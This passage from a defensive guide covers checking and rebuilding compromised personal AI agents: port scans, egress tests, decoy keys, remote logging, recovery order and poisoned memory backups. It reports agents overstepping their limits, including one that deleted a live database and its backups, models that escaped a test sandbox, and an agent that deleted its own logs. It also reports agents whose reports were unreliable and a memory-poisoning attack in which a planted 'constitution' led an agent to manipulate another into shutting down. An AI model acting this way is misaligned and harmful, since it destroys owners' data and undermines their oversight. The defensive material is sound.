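| PocketOS | Accident | A staging environment | Live database and its nearest backups | The founder discovered the deletion | Under 10 minutes |
| Two agents in a loop | Demonstration | None on the length of the job | About 60,000 tokens of the owner's budget | The owner eventually intervened | At least nine days |
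| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Accident during tests | No internet access | OpenAI's and other companies' systems | An internal investigation and contact with Hugging Face | About a week after the attack, and over two months after the first signs |

Yue and Crane noticed quickly because something they needed had disappeared. But stealing email usually leaves the originals in place, so the mailbox looks the same to its owner and she needs another way to find out.

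### Checks that don't depend on the agent

An owner can begin by scanning her own address from another network, using a port scanner such as nmap on a laptop connected through a phone. The command `nmap -Pn -p- ADDRESS` tries every port, which is useful because control panels often use ports other than 18789. If the machine has an IPv6 address, she has to scan that separately. She should scan only addresses she controls, and repeat the scan after every update or network change.

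On the machine itself, the Linux command `ss -tlnp` lists the programs that are waiting for connections. Microsoft recommends that companies watch for agent processes that start listening on new ports. If an agent process is reachable from outside when it shouldn't be, Microsoft advises isolating the machine and replacing the agent's credentials, since a visitor may have taken them before the port was closed.

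Blocked destinations also need regular tests. Once a day, a short script running under the agent's account can try to open a website that isn't on the outbound allow-list and alert the owner if it succeeds. This test can reveal that an update has removed a firewall rule. It can't prove that the isolation is complete, because it tries only one simple connection, and OpenAI's models found a way out that its staff hadn't foreseen. The firewall should therefore record the connections it refuses. If an agent that only handles invoices has tried to reach forty unknown addresses overnight, the owner should stop it and find out why, even though every attempt failed.

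A decoy credential can reveal that someone has copied an agent's keys, even when nothing is missing. The owner creates a key with no permissions at a service that logs attempts to use it, and she keeps it out of all her programs. She saves it in a file with a tempting name next to the agent's real keys and sets up an alert for any attempt to use it. Anyone who copies the folder and tries each key will trigger the alert. A decoy might also have helped at PocketOS, where the agent searched files for a working token, though the agent could just as easily have found the real one first.

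The alert has to go to an account the agent can't read, or an intruder who controls the agent could delete the alert. The decoy key triggers an alert only when someone tries it, so the absence of an alert doesn't rule out a thief who only read the stolen mail.

An agent can alter or delete logs stored on its own machine. In *Agents of Chaos*, the impostor who posed as the owner got the agent to delete its records of earlier conversations. The machine should therefore send each new log entry immediately to another computer or a logging service, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. An intruder can still stop new entries from being sent or add false ones, but can't alter entries already sent.

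The most useful log entries are the agent's tool calls, its outgoing connections and any changes to its memory, schedule or settings. Outside services also keep records, such as the mail provider's list of logins and the model provider's usage page. The owner can compare these records with the agent's own reports, which Shapira and colleagues found unreliable. Tool calls can contain passwords and private text, so she should protect the log as carefully as the mailbox.

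Collecting the records isn't enough, as OpenAI's missed warnings show. A home user won't read a thousand lines a day, but she can set up alerts for two or three events, such as a refused connection or a change to the agent's standing instructions.

### The order of recovery

Suppose the owner of the invoice agent gets an alert at 9 p.m. that somebody has used her decoy key. She doesn't know who used it or how they got it.

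She first disconnects the agent's machine. At home she can unplug its network cable or turn off its Wi-Fi. In the cloud she can use the provider's firewall to block traffic in both directions. This stops the agent from sending anything more and cuts off anyone controlling it. It is better to leave the machine running for now, because turning it off erases anything held only in its working memory, including programs an intruder never saved to disk. But if the agent is busy deleting local files, saving those files matters more than preserving the memory, and she should stop the gateway or cut the power.

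Next she revokes the credentials from a device the agent has never had access to, because disconnecting the machine has no effect on copies of its tokens elsewhere. She starts with the mailbox, since whoever controls it can reset the passwords of other accounts, and then moves on to the messaging accounts, the model key, any code or cloud accounts, and the gateway's own token. Changing a password doesn't always cancel existing tokens, so she also ends active sessions and removes connected apps and linked devices. She takes a screenshot of each list before clearing it, since the entries may disappear along with the access. She also checks the mailbox for new forwarding rules.

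This goes much faster if she has a list of every credential the agent holds. She should have written it when she set up the agent and stored it off the agent's machine. Without that list, she has to work out the credentials from a machine she no longer trusts.

Preserving evidence comes third, because copying a disk can take hours, during which an intruder can read the owner's mail. A virtual machine is easy to preserve because she can save a snapshot of its disk and often its working memory. On a physical computer, she can remove the disk or copy it from another system. She also downloads the records from her mail and cloud providers, which may keep them for only a few weeks. From this evidence she can learn what the intruder read, whom she has to warn, and when the break-in began, which she will need to know when she chooses a backup.

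Then she erases the whole machine instead of deleting only the suspicious skill, because an intruder who could run commands may have changed anything on the disk. She installs the operating system and OpenClaw from their official sources and applies all updates before connecting any account. A snapshot from before the agent's first job is also a good starting point, but it contains old software with known flaws, so she has to update that too. She gives the new installation new keys and adds back only the skills she still needs, after checking each one.

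Microsoft advises reinstalling regularly, even when nothing seems wrong. This removes changes that no alert has caught, and an owner who has done it a few times will know how long it takes.

After an accident like the one at PocketOS, the owner should still stop the agent first, but should then contact the service that held the data, because many services can reverse a deletion for a limited time. Crane was right to do this within minutes. The owner still has to revoke the credential that made the accident possible, or the rebuilt agent may find it again. She should also keep her own backups in an account the agent can't access, since PocketOS's most recent ones disappeared with the database.

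### Why a backup of the agent's memory can restore the attacker's instructions

An owner who rebuilds her agent will want to restore its memory files, because without them the agent loses what it had stored about her suppliers, her preferences and months of corrections. But if an attacker added a sentence to those files, it will influence the new agent just as it influenced the old one, even if she has reinstalled the software and changed the passwords. A virus scanner will not detect it.

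Reading the files before restoring them helps, but it might not have been enough in one of the *Agents of Chaos* cases. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a "constitution", a set of rules for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory, but the constitution itself was on a public website, where the researcher could keep editing it.

The researcher then added invented holidays, each with its own customs. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash of the date, it sent another agent a manipulative email trying to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed those people from the server when asked to enforce the list.

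A backup of Ash's memory would have contained only the link. An owner who searched it for hostile instructions would have found what looked like a reference to some house rules. After being rebuilt from that backup, Ash could have opened the page and followed whatever it contained that day. A backup would have been safe only if it was older than the link. Rebuilding Ash alone might not have been enough, because Ash had shared the link with other agents and one of them could have sent it back.

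It is therefore safer to start the rebuilt agent with an empty memory and add entries by hand. The owner can copy over details such as a supplier's name or a preferred file format after checking them. She should leave out links and instructions to the agent unless she remembers writing them. She should check statements of fact just as carefully, because they may be false, like the invented business habits in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Scheduled tasks and the files that hold the agent's standing instructions can also contain an attacker's text.

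Dated copies make the memory files easier to check. If the owner saves the files every night where the agent can't alter them, she can compare two versions and read only the lines that changed. If the evidence dates the break-in to 12 May, she can restore the copy from 11 May and then go through the later additions one at a time. If she can't establish the date, she can't trust any copy without reading all of it, and an agent that has collected notes for a year may have more than she is willing to read. In that case, letting the new agent relearn her preferences will take less time.
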